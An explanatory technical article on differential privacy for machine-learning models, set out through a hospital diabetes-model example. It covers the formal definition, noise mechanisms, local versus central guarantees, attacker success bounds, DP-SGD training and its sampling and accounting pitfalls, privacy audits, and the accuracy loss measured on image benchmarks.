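# Differential privacy for prediction models compared with local perturbation of inputs and outputs

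## What differential privacy promises and where noise can be added

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical property of randomised procedures that turn personal data into an output, such as a statistic or a trained model. A procedure has this property when changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a bounded amount. Statistical offices use DP to publish census tables, and machine-learning engineers use it to train prediction models, which learn from past cases to estimate an unknown fact about a new one. Local perturbation is a looser family of methods that add noise to single records, to the questions users send to a model, or to the model's answers. Some of these methods come with a proof that they satisfy DP, but many come with no proof at all.

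Differential privacy and local perturbation both exist because trained models can reveal information about their training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has warned that they can reveal a good deal, including whole images and snippets of text.

### Two secrets and four places for noise

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 10,000 past patients to predict whether a new patient has diabetes. The training records are private, and so is the query, the input that a user sends to the trained model. For example, a doctor at another clinic might enter a patient's age, weight and blood results, which are medical data even if that patient has never been to the hospital.

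Several parties might see these secrets. A data collector gathers the records. Here that is the hospital, but it could be a company that patients have less reason to trust. A model host runs the model and receives the queries, and users see the answers. Someone may also obtain the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its predictions.

Releasing a model's weights gives an attacker many more opportunities than answering queries does. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of release. A recipient can copy weights and examine them without limit, and the hospital cannot recall them, whereas the provider of a query service decides who may ask, how often, and how much detail each answer contains. This control gives some protection, but attacks that use only the predicted label can still succeed,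 and an attacker can store answers and try a better attack on them later.

Noise can go in at four points:

| Where the noise goes | Secret it protects | Who learns less | Who still has the raw secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, before collection | Training records | Everyone, including the collector | Only the patients |
| Training | Training records | Anyone with the weights, and users | The collector, and whoever trains the model |
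| Predictions | Training records | Users who see only answers | The collector, whoever trains the model, and (through exact weights) the host |
| Queries | The query | The model host | Only the user |

Adding noise during training or to predictions doesn't protect the doctor's query, because the host receives the query before the model answers it. Adding noise to the query before sending it can protect the query, but not the 10,000 patients whose records trained the model. A vendor who advertises a "private" model could mean either kind of protection, so it is worth asking whose data is protected.

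### The definition

Write M for the randomised procedure, say a whole training run that ends in a set of weights. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can be any outcome that a patient might worry about, such as all the weights that lead the model to predict diabetes for her. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, an outcome with a probability of 20% when her record is in the data has a probability of at least 18% when her record is absent. The limit applies in both directions because the neighbouring datasets can be swapped in the formula. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output cannot depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless.

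When δ = 0, the property is called pure DP. A positive δ allows the bound to be exceeded, and the resulting disclosure can be severe. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft of NIST's guidance, give the standard example of a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's data in full. This procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-DP as soon as δ exceeds 1/n. For the hospital, a δ of 1 in 5,000 would permit publishing one person's entire record. Engineers therefore set δ far below 1/n.

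The definition must also specify what it means for two datasets to differ in one person's data. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) uses the two usual conventions: add-remove, where one dataset has a record that the other lacks, and replace-one, where the datasets have the same size and one record differs. A replacement amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so a pure guarantee of ε under add-remove implies only 2ε under replace-one.

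The privacy unit, meaning what counts as one person's data, matters more. Near and Darais imagine a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single sale, DP hides whether this customer bought 609 or 610. It does not give the same assurance about whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because those datasets differ by many sales. The hospital has the same problem with a dialysis patient who comes in 150 times a year. If it guarantees ε = 0.1 per visit, the factors of e^0.1 multiply across the visits, so the patient's guarantee for the year is ε = 15, which is very weak. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, acknowledges that it is hard even to define the unit for free text.

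### How noise meets the definition

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the computation, which is the most that one privacy unit can change the result. If the hospital counts its diabetic patients, adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1.

The Laplace mechanism adds a random number to the result, drawn from a distribution whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|/b). The hospital sets the scale b to the sensitivity divided by ε. Moving from a dataset to its neighbour shifts the centre of the output's distribution by at most the sensitivity. This changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(sensitivity/b), which equals e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies pure DP. For the diabetes count at ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 and the result stays within 3 patients of the truth 95% of the time, an error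 too small to matter when planning a clinic.

The Gaussian mechanism uses the bell curve instead. It cannot satisfy pure DP at any ε, as Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent $\varepsilon$*, explain: far out in the tails the ratio of two shifted bell curves grows without limit, even as both probabilities shrink towards zero. The δ covers those tails. With μ for the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the smallest δ for a given ε is

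δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

Noise with a standard deviation equal to the sensitivity (μ = 1) satisfies DP with ε = 1 and δ ≈ 0.13, and also with ε = 4 and δ ≈ 0.00005. Both pairs describe the same noise, so ε means very little without its δ. Terada and colleagues add that Gaussian noise rules out publishing a record outright, which a single (ε, δ) pair is not enough to establish.

Gaussian noise is worth using, despite its extra parameter, when the output is a long list of numbers, because its scale depends on the straight-line distance by which one patient's data can move the list. The scale of Laplace noise depends on the sum of the separate changes, which can be much larger. If one patient can shift each of a million numbers by 1, the distance is 1,000 and the sum is a million. Model training produces lists of about that length.

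Privacy losses add up over repeated releases from the same data, which is called composition. In the simplest version, the ε values and the δ values each add, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 1. The total grows more slowly with Gaussian noise, whose μ values combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A hundred releases at μ = 0.1 give a total of μ = 1, whereas addition would give 10. DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, adds Gaussian noise at every step and relies heavily on this kind of accounting.

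Post-processing is any computation on a DP output that does not use the data again, and it cannot weaken the guarantee. If the weights themselves satisfy DP, the hospital can therefore answer a million queries or publish the weights with no further privacy loss to the patients. If the hospital instead trains without noise and adds noise to each prediction, every answer uses the records again through the exact weights, and under simple composition the total privacy loss grows with each answer.

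### Central and local DP

So far the hospital has held the raw records and released only noisy results, which is called central DP. According to NIST, this arrangement allows the least noise possible under DP, but people have to trust whoever holds the data, and they often want DP because they don't trust the collector.

Local DP applies the noise to each person's data before it leaves them. Let R be the randomising step on a patient's phone. R satisfies local DP if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

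Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

This formula applies to one person's data rather than a dataset. Under central DP, the output from 10,000 records must look much the same if one record changes, and the other 9,999 help mask the change. Under local DP, a patient's message must look much the same as if it came from anyone else, healthy or gravely ill, without other people's data to mask the difference. The same ε is therefore a much stricter requirement under local DP.

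Local noise makes the diabetes count much less accurate. Suppose each of the 10,000 patients codes their diagnosis as 0 or 1, adds Laplace noise at ε = 1 and sends the result to the hospital. When the hospital adds up the results, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 141 patients, compared with 1.4 in the central version. Better local methods, such as randomised response, in which people sometimes deliberately give a false answer, reduce the error by a constant factor, but it still grows with the square root of the number of people.

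The definition also applies to queries. If the doctor randomises a query before sending it, what the host sees for a patient with very high blood sugar must resemble what it sees for a patient with none of the signs. But the model's diagnosis depends on the difference between those two patients.

### From ε to an attacker's chances

In a membership inference attack, an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. If a model was trained on the records of cancer ward patients, a correct guess alone reveals a patient's diagnosis.

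Suppose the attacker starts at even odds. Let a be the probability of a correct guess when the record was in the data, and b the probability of a correct guess when it was not. Guessing "in" is one possible event on the outputs, so the definition gives a ≤ e^ε(1 − b) + δ. Guessing "out" gives b ≤ e^ε(1 − a) + δ in the same way. Add the two inequalities, solve for a + b and halve it, and the attacker's success rate is at most

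(e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε) = 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

Assuming even odds that the record was in the data favors the attacker. For any starting probability λ that it was, pure DP lets the odds λ/(1 − λ) grow by a factor of at most e^ε. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) states this bound for this attack. The table assumes δ is negligible.

| ε | e^ε | Highest success rate from even odds | Highest belief from a starting belief of 1% |
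|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

At ε = 8, the proof guarantees almost no protection against a worst-case attacker. Such values are still common in deep learning, where Kulynych and colleagues report ε < 10 as a rule of thumb.

The same arithmetic limits how useful a noisy query can be, because telling diabetic from healthy patients through the noise is mathematically the same task as telling members from non-members. If a query satisfies pure local DP at ε = 1 and half the patients have diabetes, a model that uses only the noisy query can classify at most 73% of them correctly on average.

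The bound assumes an attacker who may know every record except one. Real attackers usually know less, and this can make a very large difference. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who faces 2n candidate records, half of which are in the data. It constructs a procedure that does not satisfy DP for any finite ε but still limits this attacker to a success rate of at most two in three. A large ε therefore doesn't prove that a model leaks badly. It does mean that the guarantee is weak, and the hospital would have to rely on other evidence, such as tests with actual attacks.

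Part of the trouble is that people often reduce a guarantee to a single (ε, δ) pair. The US Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for its 2020 redistricting data, and taken at face value, this pair puts almost no limit on an attacker. Terada and colleagues went back to the original guarantee and calculated the pure ε that would restrict the attacker equally. They found it was about 4.25 for an attacker who accepts 1% false alarms, and 2.94 for one who accepts 5%. The guarantee is therefore much better than 19.61 suggests, but it is still not strong. At ε = 4.25 and 1% false alarms, an attacker could detect up to about 70% of the true cases.

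Membership is seldom what patients worry about most. They may fear that someone will pick out their record (re-identification), work out their HIV status (attribute inference) or rebuild the record outright (reconstruction). Earlier work had separate and often very loose bounds for these attacks. Kulynych and colleagues proved one that covers all of them. They start from the trade-off curve f, where f(α) is the lowest rate of missed members that any membership test can achieve if its false-alarm rate is at most α. Then

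attack success ≤ 1 − f(baseline),

where the baseline is the attacker's best chance of success without the output. The idea behind the proof is fairly simple. Had the hospital left the target's record out, the output would contain nothing specific to that record, and the attack could do no better than the baseline. Putting the record back can raise the probability of success only as far as DP allows. For pure DP at ε = 1, an attacker with a 10% chance of guessing a patient's attribute blind can reach at most 27%.

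Tighter bounds matter in practice because an engineer who overestimates the risk adds unnecessary noise. For the state-level 2020 census release (ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰), an attacker could gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline under a standard analysis. A more careful older method lowers that limit to 73 points, and the new bound lowers it to 52. Kulynych and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and capped the attacker's gain at 15 points. With the same data and permitted risk, they needed about 20% less noise under the new bound than under the older analysis, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

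Organisations have some discretion over the baseline, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that a risk figure based on an unrealistically low one can make a release look safer than it is. For public releases of a model, they suggest using the worst case over all baselines.

### What a complete claim contains

The claim "Our model is differentially private with ε = 2" is too incomplete to check. The hospital would need to specify, for example, that it publishes the model's weights, that the training procedure satisfies (2, 10⁻⁶)-DP, that neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of all the records of one patient, that the guarantee covers all training runs on these records combined, and that patients must trust the hospital, which holds the raw data. If any of these details is missing, ε = 2 could mean something quite different.

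Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, the final version of NIST's guidance (SP 800-226), arrange the factors behind a guarantee as a pyramid. In the 2023 draft, ε is at the top, the privacy unit is directly beneath it, and trust assumptions and data collection are further down, on the view that each layer depends on those below. According to Brännvall and colleagues, the final text gives loose starting points for ε: 0.1 generally gives strong protection, values below 1 are reasonable, and many deployments have used values between 1 and 20, though values at the upper end of that range do not always protect people in practice. Under the guidance, organisations that use another variant of DP should report the original parameters, because converting them to a common format loses precision.

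Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *We Need a Standard* that organisations that use DP often do not state their guarantees in full. They interviewed 12 DP experts about what a public claim should disclose. There is little legal guidance so far. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set values for the privacy parameters, and the European Data Protection Board's July 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation do not mention DP.

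### What DP leaves exposed

DP does not hide facts that are true of a whole population, and no setting of ε is meant to. If the hospital's model learns that people over 60 with a certain blood result usually have diabetes, anyone who knows a man's age and blood result can infer his likely diagnosis. The inference works equally well if his record was never in the data, though he may still feel that the model has exposed him. Finding such patterns is the reason for training the model.

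Relatives share genes and often habits, so their records can reveal something about a patient even when the patient's own record has the full protection of DP. Brännvall and colleagues list this among the limits of the guarantee. A larger privacy unit, such as the household, would cover this case but would require more noise.

The guarantee also covers only the release it describes. If the hospital publishes exact statistics from the same records alongside its private model, DP does not limit what those statistics reveal. Central DP does not protect against an intruder who copies the raw records from the hospital's server. Local DP does, as long as the collector has only ever received the noisy versions.

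## Training a model with differential privacy

If the hospital wants to publish its diabetes model or let users query it without limit, the weights themselves have to satisfy DP. Private training does this by adding noise to the finished weights, to the function that training minimises, or to every step of training. The first two methods have short privacy proofs but suit only simple models, so neural networks need noise at every step.

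### Noise on the weights or on the loss

Logistic regression is a simple model that gives each input (age, weight, a blood result) a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. Training finds the list of weights w that minimises

J(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ w·xᵢ) + (Λ/2)‖w‖².

Here xᵢ holds patient i's inputs, yᵢ is +1 if the patient has diabetes and −1 otherwise, and the loss ℓ is large when the prediction is badly wrong. The last term, the regulariser, keeps the weights small, and Λ sets its strength.

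Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, describe two ways to make such a model private. The first, output perturbation, trains the model as usual and then adds a random vector b to the weights. The density of b is proportional to exp(−β‖b‖), with

β = nΛε/2.

The proof requires inputs scaled so that ‖xᵢ‖ ≤ 1, a convex loss whose slope never exceeds 1 (a Lipschitz loss), and a strongly convex regulariser, which gives J a curvature of at least Λ everywhere. Replacing one patient then changes the slope of J by at most 2/n at any point, and because of the curvature, this moves the lowest point of J by at most 2/(nΛ). That distance is the sensitivity, and the noise is scaled to it as in the Laplace mechanism.

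With 10,000 patients, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the sensitivity is 0.02. If the model has 20 weights, the noise vector has an average length of 20/β = 0.4. This noise might change a typical patient's predicted risk from 50% to 52%, which the hospital could easily accept.

The second method, objective perturbation, draws b before training and minimises J(w) + (1/n) b·w instead. Now β = ε′/2, where

ε′ = ε − ln(1 + 2c/(nΛ) + c²/(nΛ)²)

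and c is a bound on the second derivative of the loss, which is 1/4 for logistic regression. For the hospital, ε′ is about 0.995. (If ε′ comes out at zero or below, the method adds more regularisation.) The proof runs backwards from the published weights. For any given dataset, exactly one b could have produced them, and replacing a patient changes this b by at most 2. The logarithm corrects for the way the records stretch or squeeze the mapping from b to the weights.

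Objective perturbation adds a random linear term to the loss function before training minimizes it. In the hospital example, the slope of this term is about 0.004. If the loss had only the minimum curvature Λ, the term would move the optimal weights by 0.4, as far as output perturbation does. But the data usually make the loss more curved than that in many directions, so the weights move less. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that objective perturbation generally gave more accurate models than output perturbation on real data.

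Both methods extend to models with several classes. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten, 2020) allows a loss with slope up to K, which changes the output-perturbation formula to β = nΛε/(2K). For the usual multi-class loss, K = √2. The paper also gives Gaussian versions for δ > 0. All these proofs assume the solver reaches the exact minimum, so they don't automatically cover one that stops early.

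Neural networks violate these assumptions. Their loss is not convex, so it can have many low points, and adding one patient might make training end at a different one that is far away. There is also no limit known in advance on how steep the loss can be for a single record. Adding enough noise to cover the worst case would make the model useless.

### DP-SGD step by step

The standard method for neural networks comes from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, who built on earlier work with noisy gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly takes a batch of records, averages their gradients and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. DP-SGD controls how much one record can affect each of these moves:

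1. **Sample a batch.** Include each of the N records independently with probability q = L/N, so that the batch has L records on average.
2. **Compute a gradient gᵢ for each record separately**, using the same current weights for all of them.
3. **Clip each gradient to length C.** Replace gᵢ by gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), which leaves short gradients alone and shrinks long ones to length C.
4. **Sum the clipped gradients and add noise.** Each coordinate of the sum gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
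5. **Update the weights.** Divide the noisy sum by L, multiply it by a step size and subtract the result from the weights.
6. **Account for the loss.** Add this step's privacy loss to the running total.

Once the gradients are clipped, adding or removing any one patient changes their sum by at most C. Step 4 is therefore the Gaussian mechanism from the previous section with μ = 1/σ, whatever the shape of the loss. It also matters that step 2 uses the same weights throughout. Van Dijk and Nguyen (2023) explain in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* that if one record's gradient changed the weights before the next gradient was computed, the record's influence would spread to other gradients and could exceed C.

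A low clipping limit C distorts the average gradient, probably most for unusual patients, whose gradients tend to be long. Raising C reduces this distortion but requires proportionally more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. With any C, DP-SGD cannot settle exactly on a minimum, because the average gradient shrinks towards zero as training converges while the noise stays the same size.

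### Why private training needs large batches

Suppose a model has a million parameters and σ = C = 1. Each coordinate of the noise is about 1 in size, so the noise vector has a length of about √1,000,000 = 1,000. With a batch of 500, step 5 divides this by 500, which leaves noise of length about 2. The signal, the average of 500 clipped gradients, has a length of at most 1. With a batch of 500,000, the signal can still be as long as 1, but the noise shrinks to a length of about 0.002.

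Training can still work when the noise is longer than the signal, because the noise points in a random direction at each step and partly cancels out over many steps. Abadi and colleagues trained a useful classifier of handwritten digits with batches of 600, although by the same arithmetic the noise in its largest layer was over one and a half times as long as the longest possible signal. Large networks still benefit greatly from huge batches, and *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a privately trained language model, reports an average batch size of about 518,000 text sequences. The hospital has only 10,000 patients, so it cannot use batches that large.

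### Counting the privacy loss

A patient's record cannot affect a training step if it isn't in that step's batch. Choosing batches at random therefore reduces the privacy loss from each step. This effect, called amplification by subsampling, allows training to run for thousands of steps with an acceptable total privacy loss.

Suppose a step would satisfy pure DP at ε₀ if every record took part. With the patient in the dataset, there is a probability of 1 − q that the step runs exactly as it would without her. With probability q it includes her, which makes any output at most e^ε₀ times as likely. Her presence therefore raises the probability of an output by a factor of at most

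1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1).

For ε₀ = 1 and q = 0.01, the factor is 1.017, which corresponds to an ε of 0.017. Gaussian noise also introduces δ, but the reasoning is similar. The gain depends on keeping the batches secret. If an attacker knows that a person's record was in a particular batch, the privacy guarantee for that step is only ε₀.

The hospital then has to combine the losses from all the steps. Adding up the ε values is valid but wasteful, since it assumes that every step leaks as much as its bound allows. Abadi and colleagues invented a better method, the moments accountant. It starts from the privacy loss of an output, defined as the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities with and without the patient. This loss varies with the random noise. For each of a range of values λ, the accountant computes

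α(λ) = ln E[exp(λ × privacy loss)].

These quantities add across steps. At the end, the training run satisfies (ε, δ)-DP for

δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε).

With q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, the moments accountant gives ε = 1.26. The best general composition rule at the time gave ε = 9.34 for the same training run. Newer accountants give tighter bounds by storing the whole distribution of the privacy loss and combining the distributions numerically.

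Abadi and colleagues also proved that, within certain limits, training for T steps is (ε, δ)-DP if the noise multiplier is at least some constant times q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε. With the same noise, quadrupling the number of steps therefore roughly doubles the guaranteed ε. In their example, ε rises from 1.26 to 2.55.

The batch-size example kept σ fixed, but if ε is fixed instead, the same formula gives a larger σ for larger batches. Drawing batches 1,000 times larger from the same dataset raises q by a factor of 1,000, and the same number of passes through the data takes 1,000 times fewer steps. σ then rises about 32-fold, so the averaged noise falls about 32-fold rather than 1,000-fold. Larger batches also mean fewer updates per pass, and Abadi and colleagues got the best results in their digit experiments with batches of roughly √N.

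All this accounting assumes that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step. The hospital would publish only the final weights, but *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that this does not improve the guarantee for general non-convex losses under this kind of sampling. A better guarantee would need further assumptions about the loss.

### Shuffled data with the wrong accounting

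Real code often skips step 1. The usual accounting assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently at random. Most machine-learning software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size. Abadi and colleagues said in 2016 that they shuffled for efficiency and assumed independent sampling to make the analysis easier. Poisson sampling requires random access to data that may not fit in memory, and its batches vary in size, which can force some software to recompile the training code.

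*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference between Poisson sampling and shuffling, which many people had treated as harmless. For one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Poisson sampling gives ε below 1.96, whereas shuffling gives at least 10.99. Taking the records in a fixed order gives about 11.00, so shuffling provides almost no amplification in this setting. At σ = 1.3 the values are much smaller, but the gap remains, with ε below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

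If all batches are the same size, an attacker can use other people's records to find the target's position. In a worst case, every other record has a gradient of −1 and the target's has a gradient of +1. A batch of 500 without the target then sums to −500, while the target's batch sums to −498, or to −499 if a blank record has replaced hers. In either case, if there is little noise, the attacker can identify her batch from its sum. Under Poisson sampling, whether her record is in a batch has no effect on which others are there, so the attacker can learn nothing about her position from them.

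Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, extended the result to several passes through the data. They also implemented Poisson sampling for large datasets, so difficulty is no longer a strong reason to avoid it. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) attacked models trained with shuffling and also found leakage above the Poisson guarantee. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove a lower bound on the noise that DP-SGD needs and write that most implementations still shuffle but report privacy figures calculated for Poisson sampling. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) also calls this practice common but problematic.

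Balls-and-Bins sampling can now replace shuffling and is nearly as easy to do. It puts each record into one batch chosen at random, independently of the other records. Every record is still used once per pass, but the batch sizes vary, so knowing which batches all the other records are in no longer reveals where the remaining one is. Chua and colleagues found that, at the same noise level, models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling. Privacy was similar to or better than with Poisson sampling in practical settings.

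A more general version, known as random allocation or balanced iteration subsampling, assigns each record to exactly k of the T steps. Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, tested more than 60 configurations and found that random allocation needed a noise multiplier up to 9.6% lower than Poisson sampling for the same guarantee. Random allocation can do better because, when σ is small, a record's privacy loss depends mainly on how often it is used, and Poisson sampling uses some records much more often than others by chance. Random allocation is not always better, and *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) investigates where it is at least as private as Poisson sampling.

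The guarantees for these samplers assume that nobody learns the batch sizes. A hospital training on its own server can keep them secret, but if thousands of phones send in gradients, the server can count the messages. Engineers also have to cut oversized batches down to a maximum because memory is limited. When a batch is full, removing one patient lets another take her place, so the sum of the gradients can change by 2C instead of C.

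*Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) solves both problems by adding a random number of blank records to each batch before anyone counts or cuts it. If a patient leaves, the batch looks as if it had one more blank, and nobody else's record moves into her place. In the paper's tests with a well-chosen distribution of blanks, the loss of privacy was below 1% once the average number of blanks equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. For a batch of about 500, that would be about 22 blanks.

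### What voids the guarantee

Even a correct sampler and accountant cover only what happens inside the algorithm. Engineers usually train a model several times with different step sizes, clipping limits and batch sizes, then keep the version that does best, and this choice also depends on the records. If the hospital tries 25 settings on the same patients, the μ for the whole search is about five times that of a single run. Van der Maaten's experiments leave out this added privacy loss "for simplicity", as many studies do. To account for it, Chaudhuri and colleagues train each candidate on a separate part of the data and then pick one at random, with better odds for the more accurate candidates. The privacy proof still holds, but each model has fewer records to learn from.

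Duplicates in the training data weaken the guarantee even when the code is correct, just as repeated visits did for the dialysis patient. Large text collections contain many repeats, and under VaultGemma's guarantee each copy of a repeated sequence is a separate privacy unit.

Clipping in the wrong place is worse. In ordinary training, engineers often clip the average gradient of a batch to keep training stable, and it's easy to reuse that code. But one extreme record can then swing the whole average. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a related bug in a published attempt to improve DP-SGD, where the code divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it:

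- Correct: (1/|B|) Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise
- Wrong: Σ clip(gᵢ/|B|) + noise

The correct version limits each record's contribution to C/|B| and scales the noise to match. In the wrong version, a record can contribute as much as C, so the noise may be 500 times too small for a batch of 500.

Code can also add the wrong amount of noise. *SnapAudit* (2025) lists a common mistake in which code uses the variance of the noise as its standard deviation, σ. If σ should be 2, the code uses 4, which reduces accuracy but doesn't weaken privacy. If σ should be 0.5, it uses 0.25, and the privacy guarantee fails. Tests with only small values of ε will miss this failure because a small ε needs a large σ.

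Even the division in step 5 can leak information about a patient. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the standard proof covers the noisy sum, but much code then divides that sum by the actual batch size or by q times the actual number of records. Either divisor can change when a patient joins, which changes the spread of the noise after the division. In a dataset of 100 records, one more record changes the spread by about 1%, and an attacker who knows the rest of the data can measure the spread to within 0.1% from a million noisy coordinates. In audits on small datasets, Wang and colleagues found that four published methods leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. Dividing by a number fixed in advance avoids the problem, because it only post-processes the noisy sum.

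Any other use of the records needs its own share of ε. If the hospital follows the advice to set C at the median gradient length and computes that median from its patients, it has released a statistic without noise. Rescaling inputs by the patients' average weight has the same flaw, as does stopping training when accuracy peaks on a private test set. In their digit experiments, Abadi and colleagues compressed the images with a method that learns from the data, so they added separate noise to that step. The hospital can often use public data for these steps instead, without using any of ε.

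### Auditing with planted records

Since mistakes like these are hard to spot in code, researchers also test the finished procedure by attacking it. The auditor picks a record, often a strange one that should be easy to notice, then trains many models with it and many without. A membership inference attack tries to tell the two groups apart. Let a be the share of models trained with the record that the attack correctly flags, and b the share of the others that it flags by mistake. DP requires a ≤ e^ε·b + δ, so

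ε ≥ ln((a − δ)/b).

Suppose the hospital claims ε = 1, and the auditor trains 1,000 models with the planted record and 1,000 without. The attack flags 300 of the first group and 10 of the second. Ignoring δ, the formula gives a lower bound on ε of ln 30 ≈ 3.4. Allowing for chance in both counts reduces the bound to about 2.7, which is still above 1, so the claim is false. If the attack had stayed within the limit set by ε = 1, the auditor would have learned much less, because a stronger attack might still exceed it.

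*Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) used an audit of this kind on open-source code for a new private training method. The method seemed to beat the state of the art by a factor of 30, with a claimed guarantee of ε = 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The audit compared the models' losses and showed with 99.9999999% confidence that the code leaked more than that guarantee allows.

Small errors are harder to catch. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested code that had a claimed ε of 1.27 but deliberately reduced noise. An audit that used the full trade-off curve between missed members and false alarms detected the violation when the true ε was 1.57. Audits that used only a single (ε, δ) pair missed it even when the true ε was 2.17. The full-curve audit also detected an error in code that clipped gradients after averaging them.

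Training thousands of models takes a lot of computation, and a failed audit doesn't show which line of code is wrong. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a tool that checks the program's internal steps. The tool runs the program on two neighbouring datasets, reusing the first run's noisy outputs in the second. If code that should not depend on the data still behaves differently between the runs, it leaks information. The tool also checks whether the values entering each noise step differ by more than the declared sensitivity. Tests of 12 open-source libraries, including the widely used Opacus, found 13 violations.

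## The accuracy cost of private training

Even when the code is correct, the noise makes models less accurate. The loss depends mainly on the number of records and on how much the model has already learned from public data. In published experiments, it ranges from half a percentage point of accuracy to about half of the model's correct answers.

### Image classifiers

Researchers have most often measured the accuracy lost to private training on two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as cats and ships, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million in 1,000 classes. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) surveys results on both and reruns 11 of the methods. The table combines the best figures from the survey with those from the reruns. Nearly all the methods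 date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

| Dataset | Earlier training on other images | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 1 | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 8 | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Computer-generated random patterns | 1 | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 1 | 97.8% |
| ImageNet | None | 8 | 39.2% |
| ImageNet | JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million images | 4 | 81.7% |

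Without DP, well-tuned networks trained with no outside images exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75% on ImageNet. Networks trained privately from scratch are much less accurate, even with a guarantee as weak as ε = 8.

Pretraining on public images removes most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. A network that has already learned to detect edges, textures and shapes needs the private records only to link these features to the new labels. Bao and Bindschaedler fine-tuned such a network 500 times with different random seeds. Its average accuracy was 97.8% at ε = 1 and 98.3% without DP.

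CIFAR-10 results make this approach look better than it usually is, because the dataset's images closely resemble ImageNet's. On photographs of skin lesions, the best private version of the same network reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 90.6% without DP. A hospital should probably expect a loss closer to this one than to the loss on CIFAR-10. The choice of layers to fine-tune can matter even more. On Caltech 256, a dataset of everyday objects in 256 classes, private fine-tuning of the whole network gave 31% accuracy, while fine-tuning only the last layer gave 81%. On skin lesions, though, fine-tuning only the last layer did worse than fine-tuning the whole network.

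### Which improvements hold up

Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced all 11 methods in their original settings. When they changed the dataset or the network, only seven still gave the full claimed improvement. Large batches with a high noise multiplier consistently helped, as did reordering certain layers. Two new ways of clipping gradients did not reliably improve accuracy.

The 82.5% record in the table comes from a method that adds an extra normalisation layer called ScaleNorm. Its inventors reported a single run, and new tests did not find a consistent improvement. ScaleNorm raised accuracy by about one point on its own but lowered it by about one point when combined with the better layer order. The best result in these tests for a model trained from scratch at ε = 8 was 79.8%.

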